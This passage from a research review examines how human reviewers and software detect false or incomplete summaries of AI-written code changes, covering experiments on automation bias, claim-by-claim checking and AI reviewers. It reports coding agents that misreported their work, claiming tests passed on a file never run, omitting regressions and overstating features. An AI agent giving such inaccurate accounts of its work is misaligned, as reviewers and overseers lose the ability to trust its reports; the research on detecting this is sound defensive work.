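The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between the points where they rested, because longer jumps suggest that a reader is skipping over code. The label made no difference to the jumps, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. This may be a little harsh, since someone who stares at a line for longer may be thinking harder about it. The more important question is whether reviewers found more faults, but the researchers deliberately didn't assess whether participants found the ones planted in the files.

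The prompt in the label worked as a short description of the code, and fourteen participants said they had used it. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven treated it as documentation that helped them understand the code, and two did both. The requirement group looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, while the documentation group usually read the prompt first and then the code.

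A reviewer could check the code against a PR description or use the description to understand the code. Checking should catch many false claims, but a reviewer who relies on the description to understand the code is more likely to miss them, because a false description would shape what they expect to find. Neither approach is enough to catch something the description leaves out.

The prompt also makes the timing result harder to interpret. Participants may have spent longer on labelled code because they distrusted AI, or because they had a prompt to compare the code with.

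One function in the files converted Celsius to Kelvin, but the comment inside it said Fahrenheit. The researchers didn't score what participants found, so the experiment doesn't show how many noticed the error.

A much larger experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. The commit message said whether the author had used AI, and another label gave the author's rank as junior or very senior. Mentioning AI didn't measurably change the engineers' ratings of the code or its author. The junior label lowered their ratings of the code, including its security. Neither measurably changed the number of comments they wrote.

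The lack of an AI effect is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't check how many engineers had noticed the statement about AI use in the commit message. Engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback when the message said the author had used it, and in 7 of 236 when it said the author hadn't, so some did read it. If many others ignored the message, that would be reassuring, because a false one would have misled fewer of them. But some engineers weren't reading the code very closely either. Some left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

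Smaller experiments with students, two of which Rahman and colleagues describe, have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labelled as machine-written. In a 2024 laboratory study by Tang, Chen, Ning and colleagues, 28 students repaired code written by a language model, and those who knew its origin put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better.

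Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, gave 37 students six patches labelled with different levels of urgency and author experience. Urgency affected how long the students took and where they looked, but not whether they accepted the patch. The students also rated how well each patch did what its summary claimed. This rating is closely related to whether reviewers notice false descriptions, but the researchers varied only the labels, not whether the summaries were true.

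AI reviewers have a similar weakness. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that their verdicts on identical code change with the wording around it.

### When is a description easy to check?

A description can also help a reviewer catch errors if it makes the change easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives a reason to expect this. Earlier experiments had generally found that people relied on wrong AI answers just as much when the AI explained them. The paper argues that this happened because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In its own experiments, explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance, depending on how hard the task was and how hard the explanation was to check.

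By this reasoning, the wording of a description greatly affects how easily a reviewer can check it. A reviewer can check "Raises `SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES` from 15 to 1440 in `auth/session.py`" in a few seconds, but to check "Improves session handling", they have to read the whole change and decide what counts as an improvement.

Specific wording doesn't make omissions easier to find. A very precise description might even make them harder to find, if the reviewer checks three claims, finds them all correct and assumes the list is complete.

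A study of drone supervisors suggests otherwise. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), drones explained their decisions to the people monitoring them. Crowd workers answered 62.5% of questions about the state of the mission correctly when the drone had made the right decision, but only 23% when it was wrong. Five domain experts also accepted a drone's mistaken decision and believed a person was in the scene.

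The researchers conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. However, those percentages compare right decisions with wrong ones, so they are evidence that people often believed a wrong explanation, but not of how the same people would have done without one. The researchers also suspect that time pressure played a part. A code reviewer usually has more time and can open the diff, so I expect false descriptions to mislead people less than false explanations from a drone, at least when the reviewer isn't in a hurry.

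### The missing experiment

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026), Rahman and colleagues still call for controlled studies of automation bias in the review of AI-written pull requests. Pirouzkhah and colleagues note that nobody had systematically investigated the role of pull request descriptions before their own study, which was observational.

The experiment itself would be fairly simple. Every reviewer gets the same diff with the same planted defect, and chance decides which description comes with it. For the session-timeout change, the four versions could be:

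| Version | Description |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate | Rename `check_session` to `is_session_valid`. Raise the session timeout from 15 minutes to 24 hours. |
| Omitting | Rename `check_session` to `is_session_valid`. |
| False | Rename `check_session` to `is_session_valid`. The session timeout stays at 15 minutes. |
| Absent | No description |

The researchers would then count how many reviewers in each group object to the new timeout. Comparing the accurate version with the one that omits the defect tests the first two links of the weak-link hypothesis together, because it shows how many reviewers would have caught the defect if the text had mentioned it. Comparing the version with the omission to the false one shows whether an explicit false claim lowers the count further.

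The experiment needs a version without a description because an accurate description helps reviewers. Suppose 60% of reviewers catch the defect with an accurate description, 50% with none and 45% with an incomplete one. Of the 15-point drop from accurate to incomplete, 10 points come from losing useful information and 5 from being misled. If reviewers did no worse with the incomplete description than with none, the remedy would be more complete descriptions, and there would be less reason to worry that descriptions distract reviewers from the code.

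How many reviewers would this take? Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 60% to 45%, using the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of reviews in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

Here 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection (the power). Smaller effects need far more reviews.

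| Fall in the share who catch the defect | Reviews needed per group |
| --- | --- |
| 60% to 30% | About 39 |
| 60% to 40% | About 94 |
| 60% to 45% | About 170 |
| 60% to 50% | About 384 |

The 60% starting point is a plausible guess. Unaided developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues found a median of 50% of the planted problems, and an accurate description should help reviewers find more. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in approved commits, although those bugs weren't planted and may have been harder to find.

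Two groups of 170 would need 340 reviewers, fewer than Singh and colleagues recruited. All four groups would need 680, or about 900 after correcting for the three comparisons with the accurate group. Separating the effect of being misled from the loss of information would take much larger groups, with about 1,560 reviews in each, because the difference to detect is only 5 points (50% versus 45%).

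These numbers assume independent reviews, which in practice means counting one review per person. Having each person review several changes would be cheaper, but anyone who catches one false description will probably distrust the next. The researchers could still start each person with a few ordinary changes and accurate descriptions, and leave those reviews out of the result. This would give reviewers time to form the trust they might have in an agent that is usually right.

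A single diff would also be weak evidence for general conclusions, since people may be unusually good or bad at noticing session timeouts. A better experiment would use perhaps ten diffs of different sizes, each with all four descriptions, and spread the reviewers across them. Some changes should have no defect, to show whether reviewers are finding problems or objecting to everything. For the same reason, a rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the planted defect.

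Even then, people who know they are in an experiment will probably read more carefully than they do at work. If false descriptions still misled them, that would be strong evidence of a problem, but if they weren't misled, reviewers with twenty more requests in the queue still might be.

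## Can software detect a summary that does not match the change?

Software can catch many false claims, and it can check every summary, including the ones a busy reviewer would skim. The best detector so far caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in a sample of agents' work reports and raised few false alarms. Omissions are harder to detect, and researchers have barely measured how well software does this.

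### Checking each claim

Claim checking has three steps:

1. Split the summary into claims small enough to be true or false on their own.
2. For each claim, look for evidence in the diff, or in the trajectory if the claim is about something the agent did.
3. Return a verdict on each claim, along with the lines of code or output that support the verdict.

The evidence is important because a reviewer can check a quoted line in seconds. Without it, the reviewer has to trust the verdict, which is also AI output.

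Suppose the agent in the session-timeout example wrote "Rename `check_session` to `is_session_valid`. Adds tests. All tests pass."

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renames the function | The diff replaces the old name with the new one in both files | Supported |
| Adds tests | The diff contains no test file | False |
| All tests pass | The diff can't settle this, so the checker needs the execution log | Depends on the log |

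A successful test run in the log isn't quite enough to support the last claim, because the agent may have raised the timeout afterward and never rerun the tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) therefore counts an agent's claim to have verified its work as supported only if a relevant check ran after the last change to the source code. By this rule, 4% to 6% of the runs in the study contained an unsupported claim, although an AI assistant, not a person, made these judgments. *AgentSWE* describes a similar case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required reports in both of its test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

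None of the three claims mentions the 24-hour timeout, so checking them doesn't require looking at it. A perfect checker would reject "Adds tests". If the agent then deleted those two words, the checker could approve a description that still left out the timeout.

### Checking for omissions

To find the timeout, software has to start from the diff and check whether the summary covers each part. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark that asks agents to upgrade software packages, uses this kind of check to match release notes with code. GPT-5.4 read each hunk (a block of neighbouring changes in a diff) and assigned it to one or more items in the notes, to "doc" if it only changed documentation, or to "others" if neither applied. The model then searched the "others" for changes that the notes had missed. Across 155 upgrades, this added 95 tasks to the 1,565 that came from the notes.

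Release notes leave out minor changes on purpose, so the 95 aren't necessarily errors, but they show that the method can find unmentioned work in large, real changes. The researchers also repeated the matching ten times on their largest diff, which had 986 hunks, and the assignments were identical 93.66% of the time. The method is therefore fairly stable, though the model could make the same mistake every time.

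Hunks can be too coarse for this job. In the session-timeout example, the new timeout and the renamed function are only two lines apart, so they would normally fall in the same hunk. A model that labels the hunk only as a "rename" misses the new timeout, just as a hurried reviewer would. *SWE-Chain* allows several labels per hunk, but that only helps if the model detects the second change. Checking line by line would be safer but slower.

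One check in *AgentLens* (2026) takes less compute because it doesn't use a language model. The check fails if the agent modified any file outside an allowed set. It would catch an agent that edited the payment code during a rename, but it would miss the new timeout, because the timeout is in `auth/session.py`, which the rename has to change anyway.

The checker also needs a definition of coverage. "Updates session handling" arguably covers every line of the example, so a better test is whether someone who read only the summary would know that the timeout had changed. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) has a model rate from 1 to 5 how much of a program's significant logic a summary covers, and a 4 allows minor omissions such as edge cases. A model might well treat one changed number as minor. A list of the lines that the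 summary doesn't cover would be more useful to a reviewer than a rating.

To check a work report, software also has to read the trajectory, the log of the agent's work. In one *AgentSWE* case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash recorded four regressions (things that had become worse) in the version it delivered but mentioned none of them in its report. A checker would have to search the log for such problems and then see whether the report mentions them.

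### Scoring the whole message

Older detectors give the message a single score without identifying which part is wrong. Liu and colleagues counted hallucinations by hand and also tested 26 such scores. Some measured how closely the message resembled the code or the developer's own message. Others measured a model's confidence in the words, or how much the words depended on the changed lines.

A score's ROC-AUC is the chance that it rates a random hallucinated message as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing gives 50%. The best single score reached an ROC-AUC of 61.7% on commit messages and 56.6% on review comments, and combining several scores raised these figures to 75.3% and 69.1%.

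Even the combined result is weak. Liu and colleagues fitted the combination to 717 labelled commit messages and describe no separate test set, so 75.3% may be too high. The combined detectors were right 76% to 79% of the time, but a detector that flagged nothing would have been right about 79% of the time, because about a fifth of the messages were hallucinated.

In the combined detector for commit messages, higher confidence from Qwen2.5 was a sign that a message matched the change, as one might expect if a model is less confident about statements it makes up. But higher confidence from Llama 3.1 was a sign of a mismatch. Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama was overconfident.

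### Asking a model to compare the message with the diff

A language model can also compare a summary with the change and report whether they match. Zhang and colleagues built CodeFuse-CommitEval to test this on commit messages. They took 50,000 real commits and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the messages to make them wrong in one of seven ways. After filtering, they had 32,160 original messages and 19,967 altered ones. They checked 700 of the altered messages by hand and found that 694 were wrong. Six models with downloadable weights then classified each message as matching its diff or not.

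| What the altered message gets wrong | Cases | Caught, average of six models | Caught, best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File name | 189 | 73% | 91% |
| Component | 5,242 | 69% | 92% |
| Adds a change that didn't happen | 4,140 | 66% | 96% |
| Operation, such as "add" for "remove" | 6,856 | 66% | 82% |
| Leaves out a significant change | 176 | 64% | 85% |
| Function name | 381 | 61% | 83% |
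| Purpose | 2,983 | 47% | 67% |

The paper concludes that models are better at catching mismatches (85.95% on average) than at recognizing good messages (63.8%). These two figures appear to be swapped. Weighting gpt-oss-20B's results by the number of cases of each type gives an overall detection rate of 79.92%, exactly the figure the paper gives for recognizing good messages. The same happens with Kimi-K2 and Llama 3.1-8B. So the models caught about 64% of mismatches on average, though Llama caught only 22%, and they raised false alarms on about 14% of good messages.

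Kimi-K2 caught the most mismatched messages, 85%, and wrongly flagged 17% of good ones. When Zhang and colleagues told it to reason through the steps a human reviewer would take, it caught 92% but wrongly flagged 22% of good messages.

The models did about as well on omissions as on most other types, without any separate check of each hunk. That is encouraging, but the benchmark has only 176 omissions, and the diffs average 36 lines. The filtering may also have made the test easier. Zhang and colleagues had Claude write its own message from each diff, and kept an altered message only if Claude's version agreed with the original and not with the alteration. This removed 60% of the altered messages, presumably including many of the subtle ones. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, though, and current ones would very likely do better.

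In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on AI-written review comments at the software company Atlassian. They count a comment as hallucinated if it makes at least one claim that the diff doesn't fully support. Human annotators labelled 32 of 143 comments as hallucinated. The best setup, in which Gemini 3 looked for evidence for and against each comment before deciding, reached an F1 score of 0.85. A simpler prompt reached 0.82 for about $0.009 per comment. With only 32 hallucinated comments, that difference could easily be due to chance. The low price suggests that a team could afford to check every summary.

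Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also report that HalluJudge's results agree well with developers' ratings, because developers gave a thumbs-up to between 67% and 72% of the comments it classified as free of hallucination. But that is only slightly higher than the 66% for all the comments developers rated. The ratings are also a poor test of HalluJudge's accuracy, since developers can dislike a comment for many reasons besides hallucination.

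### Checking work reports against the log

FaithDetector, from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, has the best published results on real reports. It uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the trajectory up to that point. Its checks follow the paper's classification of false claims, which includes overstated success. For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same material and asked little more than "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

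| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.24% | 4.17% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The 95% confidence interval for FaithDetector's advantage runs from about 10 to 15 percentage points, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less clear because the two methods differ in several ways. The classification may have mattered less than telling the model to go through the report claim by claim. A developer who only asks a strong model whether anything in a report is wrong can expect it to miss around 40% of the false claims.

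An agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but its code loaded more only when the user clicked a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the difference, while asking the plain question did not reveal it.

### How much is an alarm worth?

The share of alarms that are right depends on how common false claims are, as well as on the detector. Write b for the share of claims that are unfaithful, r for recall and f for the share of faithful claims that the detector wrongly flags. Then the share of alarms that are right is

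r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

The table applies FaithDetector's figures to 10,000 claims at the test's own rate of about a fifth and at two lower ones.

| Claims that are unfaithful | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1,740 | 260 | 179 | 91% |
| 2% | 174 | 26 | 220 | 44% |
| 0.2% | 17 | 3 | 224 | 7% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but when the rate is 2%, more than half of its alarms are wrong. The lower rates are realistic for some uses. Gong and colleagues used a formula that flagged 1.7% of pull request descriptions. A description usually makes several claims, so the share of false claims could be even lower.

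A tool that is right 44% of the time can still be useful if each alarm comes with evidence that a reviewer can check quickly. False alarms add up, though. The reports in the test had about six scored claims each. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a completely accurate report of that length is

1 − 0.9776⁶ ≈ 13%.

A reviewer who receives 20 accurate reports a week would get two or three false alarms. After a few months, they may start ignoring real alarms too.

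The calculation also assumes that recall stays the same as false claims become rarer. Recall might fall, because the errors that careful agents still make could be the hardest to detect.

### Are the labels right?

All these scores depend on the human labels being correct, and only a few people did the labeling. One of FaithDetector's "false alarms" concerned a claim that an installation command had created a particular file. The file hadn't existed before, and the command succeeded, but the agent never checked that the file was there. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but under a stricter rule the detector would have been right.

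A tool in daily use will also encounter the unresolved claims that the test left out. Labeling them faithful or unfaithful would be a guess, so the tool should probably have a third label, "can't tell".

### When the checker shares the author's blind spots

If an agent misunderstood its own change, a second copy of the same model could misunderstand it in the same way. Checking in the same conversation seems to make this worse. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write code patches and rate whether they were correct. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. When a model rated the patch in the same response that produced it, this fell to 0.89, mostly because it rated broken patches too highly. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, so opening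 a new conversation may be enough to avoid this bias.

The benefit of using a different model is less clear. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a model from another developer raised the figure to 56.7%. But this wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so that model may have been the better reviewer. Song also found no significant benefit from a fresh session, although the task was different from rating one's own patch.

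Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a different model may help less than one would hope. Suppose two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim only 1% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At those correlations, both models would accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims, respectively. If the second model is from the same family but accepts only 5% of false claims, the rate falls to 2.9%, assuming the correlation stays at 0.36. In this example, choosing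 a more accurate second model helps more than choosing one from a different developer.

Their measurements agree with this. Two models from the same family both accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another method of reading the models' answers, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families. The claims were simple statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, and the researchers read the answers from the models' internal activity, so the figures for code could be quite different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between more accurate models, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

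### Missing logs and hidden reasons

If a pull request on a public project comes without the agent's trajectory, a checker can't confirm "All tests pass" from the record, but it may be able to run the tests itself. *Beyond the Text* (2026) does something similar for research papers written by agents. Its checker plans a run of the code that should test a claim, examines the result, and tries again with a revised plan until it has enough evidence or reaches its budget. Rerunning the tests shows whether they pass now, which is mostly what a reviewer wants to know, but not whether the agent ever ran them. It works only if the checker can recreate the conditions the tests need, which may be difficult for a program that depends on a private database or a particular machine.

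Running the code doesn't help with claims about why someone made a change. Purpose was the hardest category in CodeFuse-CommitEval. In one example from the Apache Doris project, a developer removed a debugging line from a function that reports how many bytes a program has written. According to the original commit, this fixed a bug, but the altered message says that it makes the count more accurate "for improved monitoring". gpt-oss-20B accepted the altered message under all four prompts that Zhang and colleagues tried, including one with more of the surrounding code.

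The model's error is understandable, since removing the line could plausibly improve monitoring and there is no mention of a bug in the diff. A checker with access to the bug report could have caught the error. For an agent's change, the closest equivalent to a bug report is the user's request, which the trajectory normally contains. If the user asked only for a rename, a checker could reject a claim that they requested a longer timeout. But if the agent says it raised the timeout "to reduce login problems", a checker can't tell from the request whether that was the real reason.

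## Which review practices reduce dependence on the author's summary?

Researchers have tested few of the proposed practices on human code reviewers. Splitting changes into smaller ones reduced false alarms but didn't help reviewers find more defects, and telling reviewers about AI use had no detectable effect on their ratings or number of comments. Practices that back a summary with evidence look more promising, but the best results so far come from tests on AI reviewers.

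Reviewers who receive many pull requests don't have time to read all the code closely. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites advice to review no more than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, a reviewer who receives 20 pull requests a week, each 300 lines long, would need 30 hours to read them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a news report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 production pull requests a week. Reviewers need a guide to where to look, so the practical choice is who writes the summary and what evidence supports it.

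More reviewers now face this choice. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written rate of about 14% by early 2026.

| Practice | Tested on | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller changes with one purpose | Human code reviewers | More pull requests |
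| Claims linked to evidence | AI code reviewers, and people doing other tasks | Computing costs and access to logs |
| A second summary from the diff alone | Only a similar method, on AI security auditors | More text and some false alarms |
| Judging the code before reading the description | AI code reviewers, and people doing other tasks | Reviewers' time and patience |
| A named person who answers for the change | No direct test | That person's time |
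| Disclosure of AI use | Human code reviewers | Little effort, but the rules are often vague |

### Smaller changes with one purpose

If the agent in the session-timeout example had to put the rename and the new timeout in separate pull requests, the timeout diff would have only one changed line, and `1440` would be hard to miss even if the title were vague.

The main experiment on splitting code changes for review predates coding agents. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 28 developers and students reviewed changes to a small Java game. The changes were a refactoring and a new feature, with about 100 lines in seven files and three planted defects. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and half received them in two separate ones.

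| | One mixed request | Two separate requests | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defects found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Mean review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

Each group of 14 could have found 42 defects in total, and the groups found 48% and 40% of them. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could also have missed a real benefit. Even the result on false alarms is uncertain, because di Biase and colleagues didn't correct for testing several outcomes. A standard correction for just the first three rows would require a p-value below about 0.017.

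The pull requests had a title but no description, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting a change protects reviewers from a misleading description. The change was also fairly small. Splitting might help more with a change of 2,000 lines, where a reviewer has more reason to rely on the description.

An agent can easily split its work into separate pull requests, but the reviewer then has more of them to open and more context to rebuild. Splitting can also conflict with other rules, such as the Kilo Code project's request that contributors have no more than three pull requests open at once. And an agent that omits a timeout change from its summary may also fail to separate it from a rename, so somebody still has to check that a "rename" request contains only a rename.

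### Claims linked to evidence

A description could link each claim to something the reviewer can check. For example, "Raises the timeout" would link to the changed line. "All tests pass" would come with the command, the version of the code it ran on and the output, and ideally a note that no test covers the timeout.

Jarmak suggests asking what an explanation lets the reviewer check that was previously unavailable or took too much effort to check. By this standard, a link to a test log is useful, but three more paragraphs of reasoning usually aren't. The earlier experiments support this idea, since explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to check, but the participants weren't reviewing code.

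*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of AI reviewers. Three coding agents each attempted 113 programming tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed their code. To score the reviews, the researchers had a model compare the agents' code with reference solutions hidden from the reviewer, which produced 882 comments about problems in the agents' work. When they tried the same method on 100 human-written pull requests, it reproduced about 81% of the human reviewers' comments.

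The reviewer always had the diff and the repository. The conditions differed in what else the reviewer received from the agent's log and how it used that material.

| Added to the diff and repository | Comments matched | Matched, where the comment explains a failed task | Median cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 23.0% | 22.9% | $0.36–0.56 |
| The full log | 25.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
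| The user's request and the agent's messages | 29.0% | 30.8% | $0.45–0.60 |
| The full log, consulted after reading the code | 27.1% | 32.5% | $0.71–1.06 |
| Questions linked to evidence in the log | 30.4% | 40.4% | $1.13–2.06 |

In the last condition, the reviewer first turned the log into a list of questions, usually about eight. For each important question, the reviewer named a piece of evidence, a place in the code and a check to run. Supplying the log without this step helped much less, probably because the reviewer opened only about 10% of its text.

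Reviewers can expose false claims in a summary by testing them. In one case, an agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects and lets developers register their own conversion functions. The agent wrote that its new code would preserve this custom behaviour. The reviewer tested this by registering a function that always returns an object containing 999. The new code returned 1, so it was ignoring the custom function.

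These results probably overstate the value of the log. The reviewer given no extra material also lacked the user's request, so some of the improvement may come from knowing what the user wanted. Luo and colleagues also didn't count how many of the reviewer's comments were wrong. Only 51 comments explained a failed task, so the increase from 22.9% to 40.4% is uncertain.

The gain also depended on which agent wrote the code. The evidence-linked questions raised the match rate by 8 to 12 percentage points on code by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but by only 2 to 3 points on code by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's code had fewer problems to find, and Sol was reviewing its own work, so it may have repeated its own misunderstandings.

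Human reviewers might use such evidence better, or they might never click the links. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* lists logs, records of reasoning and AI-to-AI review among the evidence that researchers still need to test. Sharing logs can also expose passwords or private code, so Luo and colleagues recommend restricting access and scanning for secrets first.

Links also do nothing about omissions.

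### Why passing tests aren't enough

Tests catch many bad changes, and a failing test is better evidence than any description. Some developers would therefore say that these review practices don't matter much, but tests can only catch problems in the behavior they cover.

Luo and colleagues describe an agent that was adding a setting to FastAPI, a Python framework for web services. In FastAPI, developers can nest one group of web addresses inside another. If the inner group leaves the setting blank, it should follow the outer group. After the agent fixed one failing test about which setting takes priority, all 11 tests in its targeted set passed. The reviewer then tried a nested case that the tests didn't cover, and the server refused the request. The agent's code had stored "blank" as "off", so the outer group could no longer turn the setting on.

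The statement "11 tests passed" was true, but the bug was still there. A reviewer who took it as proof that the setting worked would have approved the change with the bug in it.

Tests are weaker evidence still when the same agent writes them. Jarmak warns that generated tests can repeat the mistaken assumptions in the code. In the session-timeout example, an agent that believed 24 hours was correct might write a test like this:

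```python
assert SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES == 1440
```

The test would pass and make the change look safer. A useful test would need to be based on a requirement that someone other than the agent wrote down, such as "log users out after 15 minutes".

### A second summary from the diff alone

Another model could summarize the diff without seeing the author's description, so its summary can reveal what the author left out. Software would then compare the two and show the reviewer only the differences. If the author's description mentioned only a rename, the reviewer might see "The diff also changes the session timeout from 15 to 1440 minutes."

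The second model shouldn't see the description first, because AI reviewers can defer to what they read. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with AI models that looked for security flaws in C and C++ functions. Each model received notes, some of them false, that appeared to come from a code-analysis tool. False assurances that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False claims that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, and often raised it, because the models looked for the check and found it.

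Pull request descriptions are mostly assurances, so this result is worrying for any AI reviewer that reads them. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably fix the problem. The best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new data.

Checking the notes separately worked better. A model checked each note against the code in its own call, and the auditor was then shown which notes were wrong. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the auditor's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not reduce it when the notes were true. With a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

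This is the closest available test of a second summary, but the method checked existing claims. It didn't test whether a fresh summary finds omissions, and no humans read the results.

The experiment by Luo and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a separate reading might add. On GPT-5.5's code, one version of the reviewer matched 99 of 355 comments using only the diff, and 129 using evidence-linked questions. Together the two reviews matched 157, or 44%, compared with 36% for the better review alone. Some of this gain would come from running any reviewer twice, since a model's findings vary between runs.

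A second summary takes little computing time to generate, but false disagreements between the summaries distract reviewers. Agreement doesn't prove that the summaries are complete, because both models might treat the timeout as too minor to mention.

### Judging the code before reading the description

A reviewer could read the diff and write down what it does before opening the description. A reviewer who has written "timeout is now 24 hours" will probably notice if the description mentions only a rename.

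The best evidence on reducing this dependence comes from outside code review. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making 199 participants think before accepting an AI's advice, an approach that includes asking people for their own answer first. These methods reduced over-reliance on the AI, but explanations did not. However, participants liked the most effective methods least, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking. A tired reviewer with a long queue might type anything to get past a prompt asking for their own answer.

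Reading the code first also goes against reviewers' usual habit of learning a change's purpose before inspecting it. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) also observed this habit in ten people during 34 reviews. Without knowing the purpose, a reviewer may waste time working out what the author was trying to do.

Removing the description altogether would make review worse, because the diff doesn't contain the reason for a change. A 24-hour timeout, for example, could be a serious mistake or exactly what a customer asked for. The AI reviewers that received the user's request and the agent's messages did better than those with only the code, even though nobody had checked the messages for accuracy. Reading the code before consulting the log gave a smaller improvement, but those reviewers could also search the whole log, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

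A sensible compromise would be to show the reviewer the original request first, then the diff, and the agent's description last. The reviewer would then know what change a person asked for before reading the agent's account of what it did. In the example, the reviewer would read "give this function a clearer name" and then find a new timeout in the diff, which is outside the request. Nobody appears to have tested this order on human reviewers.

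Few teams could do this for every change. Jarmak suggests adding the extra step only where careless approval would cause serious problems, and asking a question that requires evidence. "Which security settings changed?" requires the reviewer to at least look, whereas "Have you reviewed this?" can be answered by ticking a box.

Software should select these changes based on the diff, for instance by flagging any edit to login code. If it used the description instead, it would classify the timeout change as a rename and skip the extra step.

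### A named person who answers for the change

A project can require a human to take responsibility for each AI-written change. That person then has a reason to check the change before submitting it, and the reviewer can ask them about its purpose.

Such rules have become common. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) analysed 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects and well-known software organizations. Of these, 43.4% make the human contributor accountable and 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or explaining the code. Mastodon, a social network, makes the contributor "the sole party responsible for the contribution". The testing tool Vitest labels requests that seem fully automated and closes them after three days unless a person responds.

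Some projects ask for less. Gemini Voyager tells contributors that they don't need to understand every line an agent generates, so the reviewer may be the first person who tries to understand some of the code.

No experiment shows whether naming a responsible person leads to fewer missed defects. If that person has read only the agent's closing report, as may happen, their approval is based on the same text as the reviewer's. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written requests. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5%.

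It is debatable whether a developer who reviews code from an agent they started counts as an independent reviewer. They didn't write the code, but they chose the task and probably want to see it finished. In the data, whether agent-written pull requests get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether this developer is counted. For risky changes, it would be safer to require a second reviewer who didn't start the agent.

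The person accountable for a change also needs the power to stop it. Jarmak points out that naming someone without that power gives them accountability but no control. A developer who has to approve 50 requests by the end of the day has little control in practice, regardless of the policy.

### Disclosure rules

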